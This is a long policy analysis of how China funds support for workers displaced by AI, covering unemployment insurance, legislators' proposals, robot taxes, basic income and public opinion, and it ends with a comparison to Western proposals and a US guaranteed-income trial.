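Someone who loses a job to AI in China today can claim severance from the employer and, if insured, unemployment benefit. Legislators, trade unionists and economists have proposed further support. They disagree mostly about whether the company that saves on wages, an insurer, or present and future taxpayers should pay for it.

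### What unemployment insurance pays now

Employers and employees together usually pay about 1% of wages into the unemployment insurance fund. Workers can claim if they have contributed for at least a year, did not leave their job by choice, and have registered as looking for work, according to Caixin's *China’s Unemployment Insurance Fund Slips Into Deficit as Jobless Claims Rise* (2026). Local governments generally set the benefit below the local minimum wage and above the minimum living allowance, which averages 832 yuan a month in cities, according to the statistics bureau. The benefit is around 2,000 yuan a month in a typical city, so a call-centre worker earning 6,500 would lose more than two-thirds of their income. Payments stop after 12 months for people with under five years of contributions, and after 24 months for those with ten years or more.

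Li Lei of Yunnan University told Caixin that only 14.4% of unemployed people received benefits from the fund in 2023, compared with 40% to 70% in developed countries. Flexible workers are often uninsured, and people who resign usually do not qualify. If an employer offers someone a much worse job and waits for them to quit, they may therefore lose the benefit as well as the severance. Graduates looking for a first job have never contributed to the fund, so they get nothing from it when companies respond to AI by hiring fewer beginners.

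The fund also spends nearly everything it collects. It ran a deficit of 9.13 billion yuan in 2025, when spending on basic support for the unemployed rose 34% to 161.6 billion, according to Caixin's *China’s Unemployment Insurance Fund Posts Deficit as Benefit Payments Jump* (2026). In the first eight months of 2026 it took in 145.3 billion yuan and paid out 141.6 billion, according to Jinrongjie's *每收入100元就要花掉97.4元，失业保险基金紧平衡成常态，谁最受影响？* (2026).

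Nearly all of the more than 11 trillion yuan in social insurance reserves that officials sometimes cite is for pensions. Judging by the figures in DBnomics' *Unemployment Insurance*, the unemployment fund's reserve ranged from about 289 billion to 582 billion yuan between 2015 and 2023, and it is probably near the bottom of that range now.

The fund also pays refunds to employers that avoid layoffs, which came to 33.6 billion yuan in 2025, according to China Daily (2026). These refunds are too small to change a decision about AI. The bank with a 1,000-person call centre and its staff would together contribute about 780,000 yuan a year, so even a full refund would be far less than the 51 million yuan the bank could save by replacing 650 people.

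A province can pay such refunds in 2026 only if its reserve at the end of 2025 would cover at least a year, according to Zhang Hong's *人社部：上半年城镇新增就业695万人，三项社会保险基金累计结余突破11万亿元* (2026). The rule sensibly puts the unemployed first. But if it stays in force, a wave of layoffs could drain a province's reserve and leave it unable to pay the refunds meant to prevent more layoffs.

### Liu Qingfeng's AI unemployment insurance

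Liu Qingfeng is a member of the national legislature and the founder and chair of iFlytek, which sells speech-recognition AI. Before the legislature's 2025 session, Liu proposed a pilot of insurance against losing a job to AI, led by the government and run by commercial insurers. A dedicated fund would protect the most exposed jobs, and insurers would sell policies to the wider public, according to Sun in *As AI disrupts China jobs, could a dedicated insurance fund protect workers?* Companies using AI at scale would have to report how many jobs it had displaced and how they planned to help the affected workers find new ones.

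Workers who lose their jobs to AI would receive the payments, but it is less clear who would pay the premiums. If workers paid, they would be insuring themselves against a decision that their employer makes and profits from. If the state paid, the scheme would be ordinary public spending plus an insurer's fee. A levy on employers or AI developers, including iFlytek, would better fit the idea that those who gain should pay.

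Private insurers would also struggle with the risk because, unlike car crashes, many job losses from AI may well happen at the same time. Suppose an insurer promises 100,000 office workers 3,000 yuan a month each for a year after displacement. If 2% lose their jobs each year, an annual premium of 720 yuan per worker covers the claims. But one new model could make the same work redundant at hundreds of companies, and if 20% lost their jobs in a year, claims would be ten times the premiums. A government guarantee could solve this, but taxpayers would then cover the worst losses.

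Proving that AI caused a job loss would be harder still. If a design studio loses orders, buys an image generator and dismisses five people, the dismissals have several causes. A worker would need the employer to sign a document certifying that AI was the reason. Employers have good reason to refuse, because since the rulings of 2025 and 2026, a company that certifies this may also be admitting to an unlawful dismissal, which costs double severance.

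Stephen G. reports that Liu also wanted a grace period of 6 to 12 months for layoffs. This avoids the problem of pricing the risk, because the employer keeps people on. Paying its 650 workers in full would cost the bank about 25 million yuan for six months and 51 million for twelve, or up to a year of the savings. The voluntary buffer period that the State Council adopted in October 2026 has no minimum length.

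### Lü Guoquan's cap, levy and training share

Lü Guoquan, chief of staff of the national trade union federation, wanted employers to pay more of the cost. At the 2025 session, Lü pointed to measures in Spain, South Korea and Japan that China could adopt. They included a 30% limit on the share of workers a company could replace in any one post, extra taxes of 0.5% to 3% to fund unemployment benefits, and a rule that companies spend part of what they saved through automation on training.

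Under the 30% limit, the bank could replace 300 call-centre staff instead of 650. Keeping the other 350, whom it did not need, would cost it 27 million yuan a year. Those workers would keep their wages, which is better than any benefit on offer, but the protection depends on how often the limit resets. If the bank could replace 30% of the remaining staff every year, it would have 700 people after one year, 490 after two and 343 after three. The limit would then only delay the full cuts by three years, which would still help because many people would retire or leave in the meantime.

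A permanent cap would protect workers at existing companies only while those companies survived. A new call-centre firm that starts with AI and 50 employees would not be bound by the cap, because it has replaced nobody, so it could undercut the bank's supplier and take its contracts. Companies could also avoid the cap by splitting one post into several job titles or outsourcing the work, unless inspectors checked tasks and contractors as well as job titles.

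Stephen G. does not specify what the tax of 0.5% to 3% would apply to, which determines whether it would be trivial or ruinous. Applied to the bank's saved wages, it would raise 390 to 2,340 yuan a year per displaced worker. The higher amount would pay for a little over a month of unemployment benefit. If the tax applied to revenue instead, a bank with revenue of 10 billion yuan would owe 50 million to 300 million yuan, and even the lowest rate would take roughly all of the wage savings. A revenue tax would also fall on companies that used AI to expand without cutting staff. Saved wages are the fairer base but harder to audit, because the company has to estimate what it would have paid without AI.

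The same question about measuring savings applies to the training rule, but the amounts are more promising. If the bank had to spend 10% of the first year's wage savings on training, each of the 650 workers would get 7,800 yuan, about four times what Fuzhou paid for a training place in a digital occupation. The bank's obvious way to avoid the rule would be to relabel courses it already gave its managers. Stephen G. thinks such proposals may suit China because they finance themselves while local governments are short of money.

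### Proposals from the 2026 legislative session

Ma Yide, who also wants companies to report in advance on how AI will affect jobs, proposed the most complete scheme of the 2026 session. According to China Policy's *Two Sessions delegate proposes AI employment impact assessments*, Ma asked the labour ministry to study a legal standard for "technology-driven unemployment". People who met the standard would get extended benefits, larger training subsidies and a living allowance while they trained. Ma recognises that people with families often cannot afford to study full-time, even if the course is cheap.

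To pay for this, Ma suggested either moderately changing the social insurance contributions of companies that use AI above a certain scale, or creating an "adjustment fund" that companies benefiting from AI would have to support. A project that destroyed more jobs than it created would also have to fund retraining and job-search help.

Raising the contribution rate would be a poor way to collect the money, because contributions are a percentage of wages and a company that replaces staff with AI pays less in wages. Before adopting AI, the bank might pay 0.5% of its 78-million-yuan call-centre payroll, or 390,000 yuan. Afterwards the payroll would be 27.3 million yuan. Even if the government quadrupled the rate to 2%, the bank would pay only 546,000 yuan, an increase of 240 yuan for each person replaced. The adjustment fund could avoid this problem by charging companies on profits or AI spending.

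Ma's scheme, like Liu's insurance, depends on proving that AI caused a dismissal, though under Ma's scheme an official would decide. A simpler rule would extend benefits for anyone dismissed from a listed occupation, such as translation or customer service, whatever the cause. Some people who lost their jobs for other reasons would also receive money, but that seems acceptable if it avoids arguing over every case.

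Yao Jinbo, the head of the classified-advertising company 58.com, proposed a state-financed national fund to train AI talent. The fund would do little for a displaced worker, such as a 55-year-old translator, who needs income more than training.

### Taxing the replacement of workers

In June 2026 Jiang Xiaojuan, a former deputy secretary-general of the State Council, argued that governments should put safety nets ahead of more direct investment in AI. Caixin's *Former Chinese Official Proposes ‘AI Tax’ to Buffer Job Shocks* (2026) reports that these safety nets could include an "AI substitution tax". Jiang's reason was that AI can act by itself, unlike earlier machines, which assisted people. Bloomberg's *China Must Prevent Mass Job Cuts From AI, Policy Adviser Says* (2025) reports that Shan Zhiguang of the State Information Center had already described a "robot tax" as one idea scholars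 raised for redistributing companies' AI gains to disadvantaged workers.

Cai Fang makes an economic argument that supports such a tax, although Cai does not argue for one. In an article translated in Pekingnology's *Cai Fang's prescription for AI job disruption in China*, Cai writes that replacing workers brings a company an immediate return, while creating jobs often benefits society only later. The company therefore leaves part of the cost of displacement to other people, much as a polluting factory does. Cai instead wants public policy to bring forward the social returns from creating jobs.

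The tax could equal the pension contributions a company no longer pays for the people it replaced. At 16% of a 6,500-yuan monthly wage, the bank would owe 1,040 yuan a month per worker, or about 8 million yuan a year for all 650. That would make up the pension system's loss, but the tax would have to be higher to support the workers too.

Zhang Bin, a member of the legislature's advisory body, argues in China Daily's *Market reforms key to tap AI job creation potential, says CPPCC member* (2026) that AI makes market reform more important, since new industries can provide new jobs. Zhang was not discussing a robot tax, but someone with this view could object that it would discourage the investment those industries need to grow. The objection is weak in the bank's case, because the bank would still save nearly 43 million yuan a year after paying 8 million, so it would automate anyway.

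The tax would matter more to a company that barely gains from automation. Stephen G. cites a clothing manufacturer who leaves an automated line idle because starting it costs so much and experienced workers make better clothes. If the tax kept a few more lines like this idle, China would lose very little output.

A harder objection, from research that Cai cites, is that automating part of a job can allow less skilled people to do the rest. Navigation software, for example, replaced a taxi driver's knowledge of the streets and so opened the job to newcomers. A tax on the software would hurt those newcomers. The government could instead tax companies for cutting staff, but then a company that started out with AI and almost no employees would pay nothing. The government would probably have to accept one of these faults, and taxing profits more heavily might be simpler than trying to identify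 robots.

Paying companies to keep workers looks politically easier. Scanlon (2026) writes in *The Political Limits of China's AI Diffusion Ambitions* that an official at the 2025 session floated an "AI + Employment" package of tax incentives, wage subsidies and possible limits on automation in some jobs. The treasury would pay companies for as long as they employed people. The evidence for lasting effects is discouraging. Stephen G. cites 2023 research in which subsidies were associated with higher employment when companies received them, but the gains reversed a year later.

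### Basic income

A universal basic income is a regular payment to everyone, with no means test or work requirement. Nobody has to prove that they lost a job to AI, and it covers graduates and couriers whom unemployment insurance does not. Taxpayers fund it and also receive it.

The difficulty with a basic income is its total cost. Giving all 1.405 billion people the average urban living allowance of 832 yuan a month would cost 14 trillion yuan a year. That is 10% of GDP and about 65% of the 21.6 trillion yuan in general budget revenue that People's Daily (2026) reports for 2025. The net cost would be lower, since the payment could replace some existing benefits and the state could tax it back from the well-off. But China collects little personal income tax, so it would need new ways to tax the payment back.

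China could conceivably afford 832 yuan a month now, but that is only about an eighth of the call-centre worker's old wage. Paying 3,000 yuan a month, which might support an adult in a cheaper city, would cost about 51 trillion yuan a year, or 36% of GDP. A basic income that replaced a lost salary would have to wait until AI had made the country much richer.

Some Chinese authors favour at least trying a basic income. Scanlon reports that in February 2026 Cai called for exploring one, and for subsidising low-productivity work such as the performing arts and businesses with "nostalgic value" such as bookshops. The Pangoal Institution's plan goes further towards regular payments for all. By contrast, Li Wenlong worries about idleness, and officials have warned against "welfarism".

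Cai replies that people whose skills have lost their value may be acting sensibly when they wait. Nobody can tell them which skill will be safe in five years, so they need time to retrain, try something and perhaps fail. Cai also cites a review in which the economist Joseph Stiglitz argues that welfare does not weaken people's sense of responsibility or effort. But Stiglitz was writing about welfare states, where most unemployment benefits require people to look for work.

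Cai writes more frankly in a 2024 article that basic income may let some displaced workers choose not to return to ordinary work, and counts this among the possible outcomes once productivity is high enough. Cai and Li could therefore agree about what people would do but disagree about whether it was a problem.

### Cai Fang's "Chinese-style welfare state"

Cai does not want China to copy basic income wholesale. Cai's larger proposal, from 2024, is a "Chinese-style welfare state", in which people qualify for benefits and services as residents, children or pensioners, without proving that they deserve help. Current and future taxpayers would pay for it. Cai wants it built at the speed of Moore's law, the rule of thumb that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, and wants free education to begin at age three or four.

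In the June 2026 article, Cai treats basic income as a guide for improving schemes that China already has. The minimum living allowance would reach more people and pay more. The pension scheme for rural and non-working urban residents would become a flat payment to every older person, with no contributions required. Minimum wages would move towards living wages, which employers would pay.

The first two steps would cost far less than a basic income. About 39 million people received the living allowance at the end of 2025. Doubling that number would cost at most 310 billion yuan a year at present rates, and probably less because the allowance only tops up low incomes. Raising the residents' pension by 400 yuan a month, roughly to the level of the rural allowance, would cost about 860 billion yuan a year for its 180 million recipients. Together, the two steps would cost around 0.8% of GDP.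 Although they would do little for a 35-year-old programmer with savings, they would limit how poor a displaced worker's family could become.

The living wage is harder to reconcile with Cai's earlier idea of using public services to hold wages down and so discourage automation. A higher wage floor would encourage automation, at least in jobs that AI can do.

To argue that China can afford a larger welfare state, Cai compares it with countries whose GDP per person is between 12,000 and 30,000 dollars. In 2020 Chinese government social spending was 17.8% of GDP, or 71% of those countries' average, which was therefore about 25%. Closing the gap today would take an extra 10 trillion yuan a year. Cai would fund part of this by spending less on physical investment, where returns are falling. The comparison shows that countries at a similar income level can run larger welfare states, but not that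 China could build one quickly with an ageing population and tax revenue that grew only 0.8% in 2025.

Cai accepts that economists had good reasons to fear paying out gains before they arrive, because doing so can lead to debt and populism, but thinks weak consumer demand and the promise of AI have changed the situation. Cai also cites the investor Ray Dalio's point that one party's debt is another's asset. If the borrowing pays for healthier and better-educated workers, later generations inherit something valuable as well as the debt.

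That answer is only half convincing. When Chinese savers hold the debt, the country does owe the money to itself, but the taxpayers who cover the interest are not the same people as the savers who collect it. The case for borrowing then depends on what the money buys. Preschool places could raise output decades later, whereas the good reasons for paying an 80-year-old's pension do not include higher future productivity.

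### The bill for 10 million people

China has paid for large planned job losses before. From 2016 to 2020, the central government committed 100 billion yuan to support workers from industries with too much capacity. Stephen G. divides the sum among an estimated 1.3 million coal workers, which gives about 77,000 yuan each. But the fund also covered steel, where officials expected another 500,000 people to lose their jobs. Divided among all 1.8 million workers, it comes to about 55,600 yuan each. That is roughly eight months' pay for an average production worker in 2025, based on the National Bureau of Statistics' *Average Annual Wages of Employees in Urban Units in 2025*. Beijing also expected local governments to contribute similar sums.

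The table scales these amounts to 10 million people, a seventh of the 70 million whom Citigroup thinks AI could displace.

| Support | Yuan per person | Cost for 10 million people | Share of 2025 GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment benefit of 2,000 yuan a month for a year | 24,000 | 240 billion | 0.2% |
| Central heavy-industry money, coal and steel | 55,600 | 556 billion | 0.4% |
| The same money, if only coal workers had received it | 76,900 | 769 billion | 0.5% |
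| Coal and steel, with an equal local contribution | 111,000 | 1.11 trillion | 0.8% |

Unemployment insurance could not pay for this. Paying ordinary benefits to 10 million more people for a year would cost more than the roughly 207 billion yuan the fund collected in 2025. The 556 billion yuan equals nearly three years of the fund's income and is probably well above its whole reserve.

China as a whole could manage this sum, which equals about a tenth of the 2025 budget deficit of 5.66 trillion yuan. Spread over five years, it would be 111 billion yuan a year. The same support for 70 million people would cost 3.9 trillion yuan, or 2.8% of GDP, which is large but could be spread over a decade or more. These are minimum figures, because wages have risen since 2016 and the money was never meant to support anyone permanently.

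Local governments would have the most trouble paying their share. Subtracting central revenue from the national total leaves them about 12.2 trillion yuan of their own, so a matching 556 billion would take 4.6% of one year's income. Some already can't pay their existing staff in full. Stephen G. reports that some local civil servants used to be promised at least six months' wages a year, with a target of eight, and are now promised three, with a target of six. A city that lost its call centres would also lose tax revenue just when it had to pay its share.

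Wuhai, a coal city in Inner Mongolia, had better conditions. Central money helped state-owned firms pay for early retirement, severance and overdue wages, and the city attracted chemical plants that by 2020 employed more people than coal mining did. State policy was closing the mines, so officials knew where the workers were and had accepted some responsibility for them. When private companies replace office staff a few at a time, no official orders a closure and nobody has a list of who needs help. It is also hard to say which industry would provide new jobs, as the chemical plants did in Wuhai.

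The central government would therefore have to provide most of the money. It could raise a good deal without a new tax. China Daily reports that cuts in employers' unemployment premiums were worth 187.2 billion yuan in 2025, so reversing them for three years would cover the 556 billion. But higher premiums would make remaining employees slightly more expensive relative to the software, which is a reason to prefer central borrowing or a tax on profits.

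## What the public says, and what it is able to say

The generosity of these schemes will depend partly on how worried the public is and whether officials hear about it. Chinese citizens cannot vote out a government that handles AI badly. Officials learn what people think from surveys, petitions, lawsuits and arguments online, and the state has some influence over all of these.

### What the surveys measured

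S&P Global surveyed 1,000 Chinese adult internet users in June 2025, and 47% agreed strongly or somewhat that they were afraid AI "could someday eliminate my job" (*Consumers in Asia-Pacific and the US fear AI-related job losses*, 2026). In the United States, 45% had agreed three months earlier, a difference within the margin of error. In South Korea and India, about two-thirds agreed.

Only 9% of Chinese respondents aged 18 to 24 agreed strongly, compared with 22% of Americans of that age. Among Chinese respondents aged 55 and over, 55% agreed at least somewhat. That result is odd because many Chinese people of that age have already retired, and it may partly reflect sampling error. If 200 of the 1,000 respondents were in this older group, the margin of error for that figure would be about seven points.

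The Tencent Research Institute's September 2025 survey of more than 3,000 internet users found the opposite pattern by age, with younger respondents reporting more anxiety about their occupations, according to ChinaTalk's *How Chinese make sense of the AI future*. Nearly 80% worried that AI would make their professional skills less valuable, much higher than S&P Global's 47%, probably in part because skills can lose value without the job disappearing. Du Qinchun, a part-time translator in Chengdu, gets extra work training an AI model to translate, but told Chan and Fu (2026), in *Workers in China worry over being replaced*, that pay in the industry had fallen by more than half. An actress in short dramas cut her fees by a third, and production teams now offer her half her old daily wage, according to The Star's *Sink or swim* (2026).

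Two other results are harder to interpret. In 2025 People's Daily reported that 71.59% of young respondents were concerned about "high-quality employment and the impact of AI technology", their second-biggest worry, after the cost of housing and living. The wording combines two concerns, so someone who simply could not find a good job would also have said yes. *Survey reveals job concerns in time of AI* (Zhou, 2026) reports that around 80% of better-off parents worry about AI's effect on their children's future employment, but only about a quarter have done anything concrete about it.

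Online surveys miss the roughly one-fifth of the population that does not use the internet, many of whom are older or live in villages. They also tend to reach too few people who do physical work. ChinaTalk roughly estimates that 72% of Chinese workers must be physically present to do their jobs, compared with 47% in the United States. A sample with too many office workers would overstate the share of people threatened by today's chatbots and agents. It could also understate the fear of robots, which are a greater concern for drivers and couriers.

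### Why people can like AI and fear it

Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 32 countries, found people in Asia and Latin America more excited about AI and people in Europe and North America more nervous. China has been among the most enthusiastic countries. In the 2024 edition, 83% of Chinese respondents said that AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. Ipsos cautions that its Chinese sample is more urban, educated or affluent than the general population.

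Ipsos also finds that the excited and the nervous are often the same people. A bookkeeper may be glad that a free chatbot can help a child with homework and still fear that the employer will buy one to do the bookkeeping. The survey questions differ in the same way, as one is about products and the other about "my job".

National pride and recent experience with technology add to the optimism. The investor Bob Chen told ChinaTalk that the country has convinced its people to see AI as a point of pride, particularly since DeepSeek's success. Wang Hanyang, a writer who once ran an AI company, spoke to ChinaTalk from a remote town in Yunnan that had got a new highway only a few years before. He said that people who have watched technology improve their lives truly believe it is good.

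Some apparent enthusiasm for AI is closer to resignation. Asterisk's *China's Last Bus* calls the word "enthusiasm" misleading and traces the attitude to the 1990s, when state firms began laying off workers by the million, an upheaval people also thought inevitable. On this account, Chinese society learned then that adapting was the only permissible response. Fei Zhaojun, a 40-year-old programmer in Beijing, lost his job along with about 160 colleagues two weeks after his boss asked him whether AI could soon replace human coders. He told Chan and Fu that "you just have to use it as everyone else is using it."

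Selena Guo of the advisory firm China Policy describes a similar fear, that employers will hire whoever already knows the latest tool. The widespread use of AI is therefore weak evidence that people approve of what it does to their jobs. But Shujing He, an analyst in Beijing, sees "far less anti-AI sentiment" in China than elsewhere, and says that people who worry about being replaced are often eager to try their own AI businesses.

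### From the Wuhan taxi drivers to the voice actors

In mid-2024 taxi drivers in Wuhan petitioned the city to restrict Apollo Go, Baidu's driverless taxi service, and the dispute spread across social media. Scanlon reports that authorities then spent several months withholding the company's approvals for new vehicles and expansion into more cities. The timing suggests that the protest was a reason, though Scanlon cites no official explanation.

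The freeze did not stop the service for long. Baidu reported 3.1 million fully driverless rides in the third quarter of 2025, about three times as many as a year earlier. An industry representative told Scanlon that Meituan, the largest food-delivery platform, had limited its use of driverless delivery vehicles because officials wanted to protect its couriers. If this single account is right, officials had begun to act before couriers complained.

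State media changed their tone too. Xinhua had said that people who saw driverless cars as a monstrous threat were like a sock knitter who smashes a knitting machine. According to ChinaTalk, as the frustration persisted, state-affiliated outlets increasingly treated fear of automation as a legitimate problem for the government to solve.

At the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen in November 2025, a DeepSeek representative warned that AI would eventually free people from work altogether and that this would "shake society to its core", Stephen G. reports. The representative suggested that replacing most human jobs would be the mark of the AI revolution's success, and wanted AI companies to tell the public which jobs could go first. The Chinese government organises the conference, so the subject is evidently not taboo. DeepSeek could produce such a list with little effort, but it would be more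 useful to a student choosing a degree than to a 50-year-old bookkeeper.

The next month Beijing's labour bureau publicised the map-data case, and state media said the decision gave workers peace of mind. On Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, many users saw only another company trying to lay people off without paying severance, and commenters complained that the law does not punish employers enough. Another user described an employer that has to hire hundreds of graduates every year but has no work for them, so most resign or lose their jobs within a year. We can't tell from anonymous posts how common this is, but these users' distrust is mostly of employers and weak enforcement, and they see AI as the latest excuse for layoffs.

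In March 2026 several well-known voice actors publicly protested that companies were copying their voices without permission to train and sell AI. They have no industry-wide union contract, so they relied on publicity and the courts. They were in a better legal position than most workers, because the Beijing Internet Court held in 2024 that using a recognisable voice for AI speech without specific consent can infringe the speaker's rights. A bookkeeper has no similar right over a way of doing accounts. The developer Zhou Tianyi made this point, intentionally or not, with colleague.skill, a program presented as a way to "distill" co-workers so that they remain useful after AI has replaced them.

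### Different speakers, different worries

Drivers and couriers talk about this month's income, and the Wuhan drivers asked for a limit on the machines. Graduates and office workers worry more that their long investment in education will be wasted. Chinese households spend 17.1% of their income on education, according to ChinaTalk, largely in the hope of a good desk job. Few graduates and office workers ask for a limit on AI. They learn the new tools and compete with one another, which makes it harder to act together. Technology workers have also become suspicious of their employers' vocabulary. Chen (2026) reports in *For China's tech workers, AI 'optimisation' sounds like 'unemployment'* that they worry their companies will "optimise" them out of a job.

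Executives disagree about AI's effects and about taxing robots. During the legislature's 2026 session, heads of state-owned firms said on the state broadcaster CCTV that AI would bring major restructuring, but the chairman of the carmaker Changan expected it to turn a fading business into a "sunrise industry", according to Gulf Times' *China pins hopes on society-wide AI push to add jobs*. Wang Xingxing, who founded the robot maker Unitree, would let the state take a share of what robots produce. Cai Lei, a former vice-president of JD.com, objects that such a tax would drain companies' resources while they compete internationally. Wang's position is more surprising because a tax on robots could reduce Unitree's sales.

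State media emphasize new jobs. In a commentary on the employment of 2026 graduates, the news site Huanqiu acknowledged that people were anxious but said it was more important to find the opportunities. It reported 3.5 openings for every qualified AI specialist. *China's AI Jobs Problem* (Farquharson, 2026) reports that People's Daily has recently promoted data labelling, AI video generation and the training of industrial robots as promising work. The technology analyst Poe Zhao sums up the coverage as "learn this AI tool, get a high-paying job". This is sound advice for some readers, but the shortage of specialists does not help applicants who cannot qualify for those jobs.

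The trade unions are in the most awkward position. The official federation has about 300 million members on paper and must support the Party's policy of spreading AI. Eli Friedman, a sociologist at Cornell University, says that the state tells union officials to represent workers but forbids them to confront management or lead a strike. When workers in Shenzhen tried to organise independently in 2018, some of them went to jail. The federation's newspaper, *Workers' Daily*, has therefore used the June 2026 editorial and a four-part series on workers' rights to ask for protection from AI's effects without opposing the adoption of AI.

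### Censorship, publicity and quiet layoffs

Chinese censors do not seem to routinely suppress complaints about AI and jobs, since memes about being replaced have repeatedly gone viral. This fits a 2013 study by the political scientists Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts, which found that censors tolerated a good deal of criticism but deleted posts that might lead to collective action. A programmer can probably write that AI took their job, but inviting 160 former colleagues to meet outside the office is much riskier.

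The state also shapes the record by choosing which rulings to publicise as typical cases and which to withdraw. According to ChinaTalk, officials removed over 11 million cases from the national judgments website over three months in early 2021, some because they touched on sensitive terms. The four published rulings on AI dismissals all favoured the worker, but nobody outside the system can tell how many workers have lost.

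Chinese companies cut jobs gradually and avoid mass layoffs, according to Reuters' *China Inc Deploys 'Quiet' Layoffs As AI Adoption Outpaces Job Creation* (2026). The government has reportedly warned employers, especially technology companies, not to cut jobs openly, and The Next Web adds that companies which raise productivity with AI but keep their staff are more likely to get favourable treatment. Companies therefore have a reason to keep staff and to hide any cuts they do make. When they announce fewer layoffs, journalists have less to report and the public has less to be angry about.

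The October 2026 guidelines end by telling labour and planning departments to strengthen "publicity and guidance" and create a good social atmosphere for employment and entrepreneurship, according to Xinhua's Chinese summary. Chinese policy documents often close with words like these, so they are weak evidence of a special campaign. In practice they will probably lead to more articles about data labellers. The same departments also coordinate the early-warning measures, so a local official who has to report trouble while keeping the mood positive has a reason to report it late.

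Silence is also hard to interpret where people have little power to object. Data centres have provoked local opposition in the United States but cause almost no public argument in China. Residents of Guizhou, a province with many data centres, told a student doing field research that the centres had "pretty much no impact to ordinary people like us". That may be true, but villages own rural land collectively, and village heads often make deals without the residents' real consent, so residents who expected objections to fail might give the same answer.

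### Did anger change policy for delivery riders?

Less than a year after *Renwu* exposed how delivery algorithms endangered riders, regulators told platforms to set delivery times with a "moderate algorithm" instead of the strictest one. The public outcry more likely explains why regulation of the platforms included riders than why it happened at all, since Alibaba's fine in April 2021 suggests that regulation was coming anyway.

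The matter was still unsettled in October 2025, five years after the exposé, when the leadership approved further opinions on "new employment groups", the official term for platform workers such as couriers. Xinhua published the opinions the following April. According to a translation in the newsletter Sinocism (2026), they aim to strengthen the "service and management" of these workers, which suggests that officials want to supervise them as well as help them. Enforcement is also a problem. Stephen G. cites the sociologist Ching Kwan Lee, who argues in *Against the Law* that violations are built into the system because Beijing expects the same local officials to attract business and to enforce labour law.

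Local officials do respond to the public. In field experiments that Scanlon cites, 36% of queries to local governments in China received an answer, compared with 22% in the United States. Answering a query is much less than changing a policy, though, and the riders had several advantages in getting policy changed. Their injuries were visible, everyone knew which companies set the delivery times, and the platforms could pay for the remedy. The Wuhan drivers could also name a company, but their demands conflicted with the government's plans for driverless cars, and they got a delay of a few months.

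Graduates whom no company hires are in a weaker position than either group. No employer has dismissed them, so they have no case to publicise and no company to blame, and helping them would probably cost the state money. Public anger is therefore more likely to bring stricter rules on dismissals, perhaps including a compulsory buffer period, than help for people whose jobs companies never advertised.

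## How Western proposals differ

Chinese courts and officials mostly try to keep people in their jobs or make employers pay when they end those jobs. Most recent American proposals would replace lost income, on the assumption that many jobs may disappear, while European countries do some of both. The table compares these approaches on five questions and separates laws in force from bills and from essays by AI companies, because much of what people call the Western approach has not become law. The row on bills refers to Senator Bernie Sanders's plan for a public fund that would own half of the largest American AI companies.

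| | What it protects | When the state acts | Who pays | Who owns the gains | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese law and guidelines | Mainly the job | Mostly after a dismissal | The employer | Shareholders, including the state | The dismissed worker |
| US law | Neither job nor income very far | After the employer decides, 60 days before the cuts | Employers and workers | Shareholders | Workers in court; unions with a contract |
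| German law | The job, then the income | Before the employer carries out its plan | Employers and insurance funds | Shareholders | Works councils and workers |
| The Sanders bill | Income | Now | AI companies' shareholders | Half to the public | Nobody yet |
| AI companies' proposals | Mainly income | As unemployment rises | Taxpayers, perhaps AI companies | Citizens, in part | Nobody |

### Protecting the job or the income

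In every US state except Montana, employers can generally dismiss a worker without giving a reason, as long as the real reason is not an illegal one such as race. If Zhou, the quality checker in Hangzhou, had worked in Texas, the company would have owed no severance for replacing Zhou with AI unless a contract promised it.

The most detailed plan for protecting income instead is a framework for US policy that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published in June (Anthropic 2026). It sorts measures into three tiers by unemployment rate. At around 5%, the government would open investment accounts for citizens, pay for training tied to particular employers, and give tax credits to companies that move staff into new roles when they adopt AI. At around 10%, it would extend unemployment insurance and make monthly payments to people whose benefits had run out. New entrants to the workforce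 who had looked for work for some time without success would also qualify, whereas China's unemployment fund pays nothing to graduates in that position. If unemployment passed its historical peak, benefits would converge on a common minimum. Anthropic lists basic income among the ideas to study at that point but does not yet advocate it.

One measure in the lowest tier, wage insurance, fits the Chinese debate well. The government temporarily tops up the pay of displaced workers who take worse-paid jobs. If it covered half the difference, a call-centre worker who earned 6,500 yuan a month and became a carer on 4,000 would get an extra 1,250. Cai Fang also wants society to support pay in such jobs, but not only during a transition. Anthropic cites American research in which wage insurance raised employment enough to pay for itself, and notes that studies in Canada and Germany were less encouraging.

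OpenAI's ideas are looser, and its *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes them as "intentionally early and exploratory". They include a public wealth fund, taxes on automated labour and a 32-hour week, according to The Next Web (2026). The shorter week resembles the cut in statutory hours that Bai Junfei and colleagues propose for China. Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI's new industrial policy for the intelligence age is a policymercial* dismisses the paper as marketing copy. This criticism is fair for the passage asking policymakers to help workers start companies with AI, but less fair for the tax ideas, which could cost OpenAI money.

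### A trial of 1,000 dollars a month

*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (2024), by Eva Vivalt, Elizabeth Rhodes and colleagues, reports the strongest recent evidence on regular cash payments, from a trial in Texas and Illinois. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, helped fund the trial. The researchers recruited 3,000 people aged 21 to 40 with low household incomes. They gave 1,000 of them $1,000 a month for three years without conditions, and the other 2,000 people $50 a month. Because the researchers chose at random who got the larger payment, that payment is the most likely cause of later differences between the groups.

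Those who got the larger payment worked about 1.3 hours a week less than the others, and the share working or looking for work was 2 percentage points lower. Their income apart from the payments was about $1,500 a year lower. A later version of the paper gives larger differences of 3.9 points in the share working or looking for work and about $2,000 in income. The larger payment was worth $11,400 a year more than the smaller one, so those who got it still ended up more than $9,000 a year better off. They spent more of the time they gained on leisure than on anything else. The researchers found no improvement in the quality of their jobs and no clear effect on education overall.

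The results give some support to Li Wenlong's worry about idleness, and little to Cai's hope that people with a secure income would use the time to retrain. Banerjee and colleagues found no such fall in work, but the trials they examined involved much smaller payments.

But the trial can't show what a basic income would do after AI had eliminated many jobs. Most participants could probably find work if they wanted it. When applicants outnumber jobs, someone who works less leaves an opening for somebody else, so society loses less. The payments also went to too few people to change local wages or prices, and the researchers did not have to raise taxes to fund them.

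### Before or after the employer decides

The federal Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act of 1988 requires larger US employers to give 60 days' written notice of mass layoffs, which comes after the employer has decided to make them. New York, Connecticut and California now address AI in their own versions of the law.

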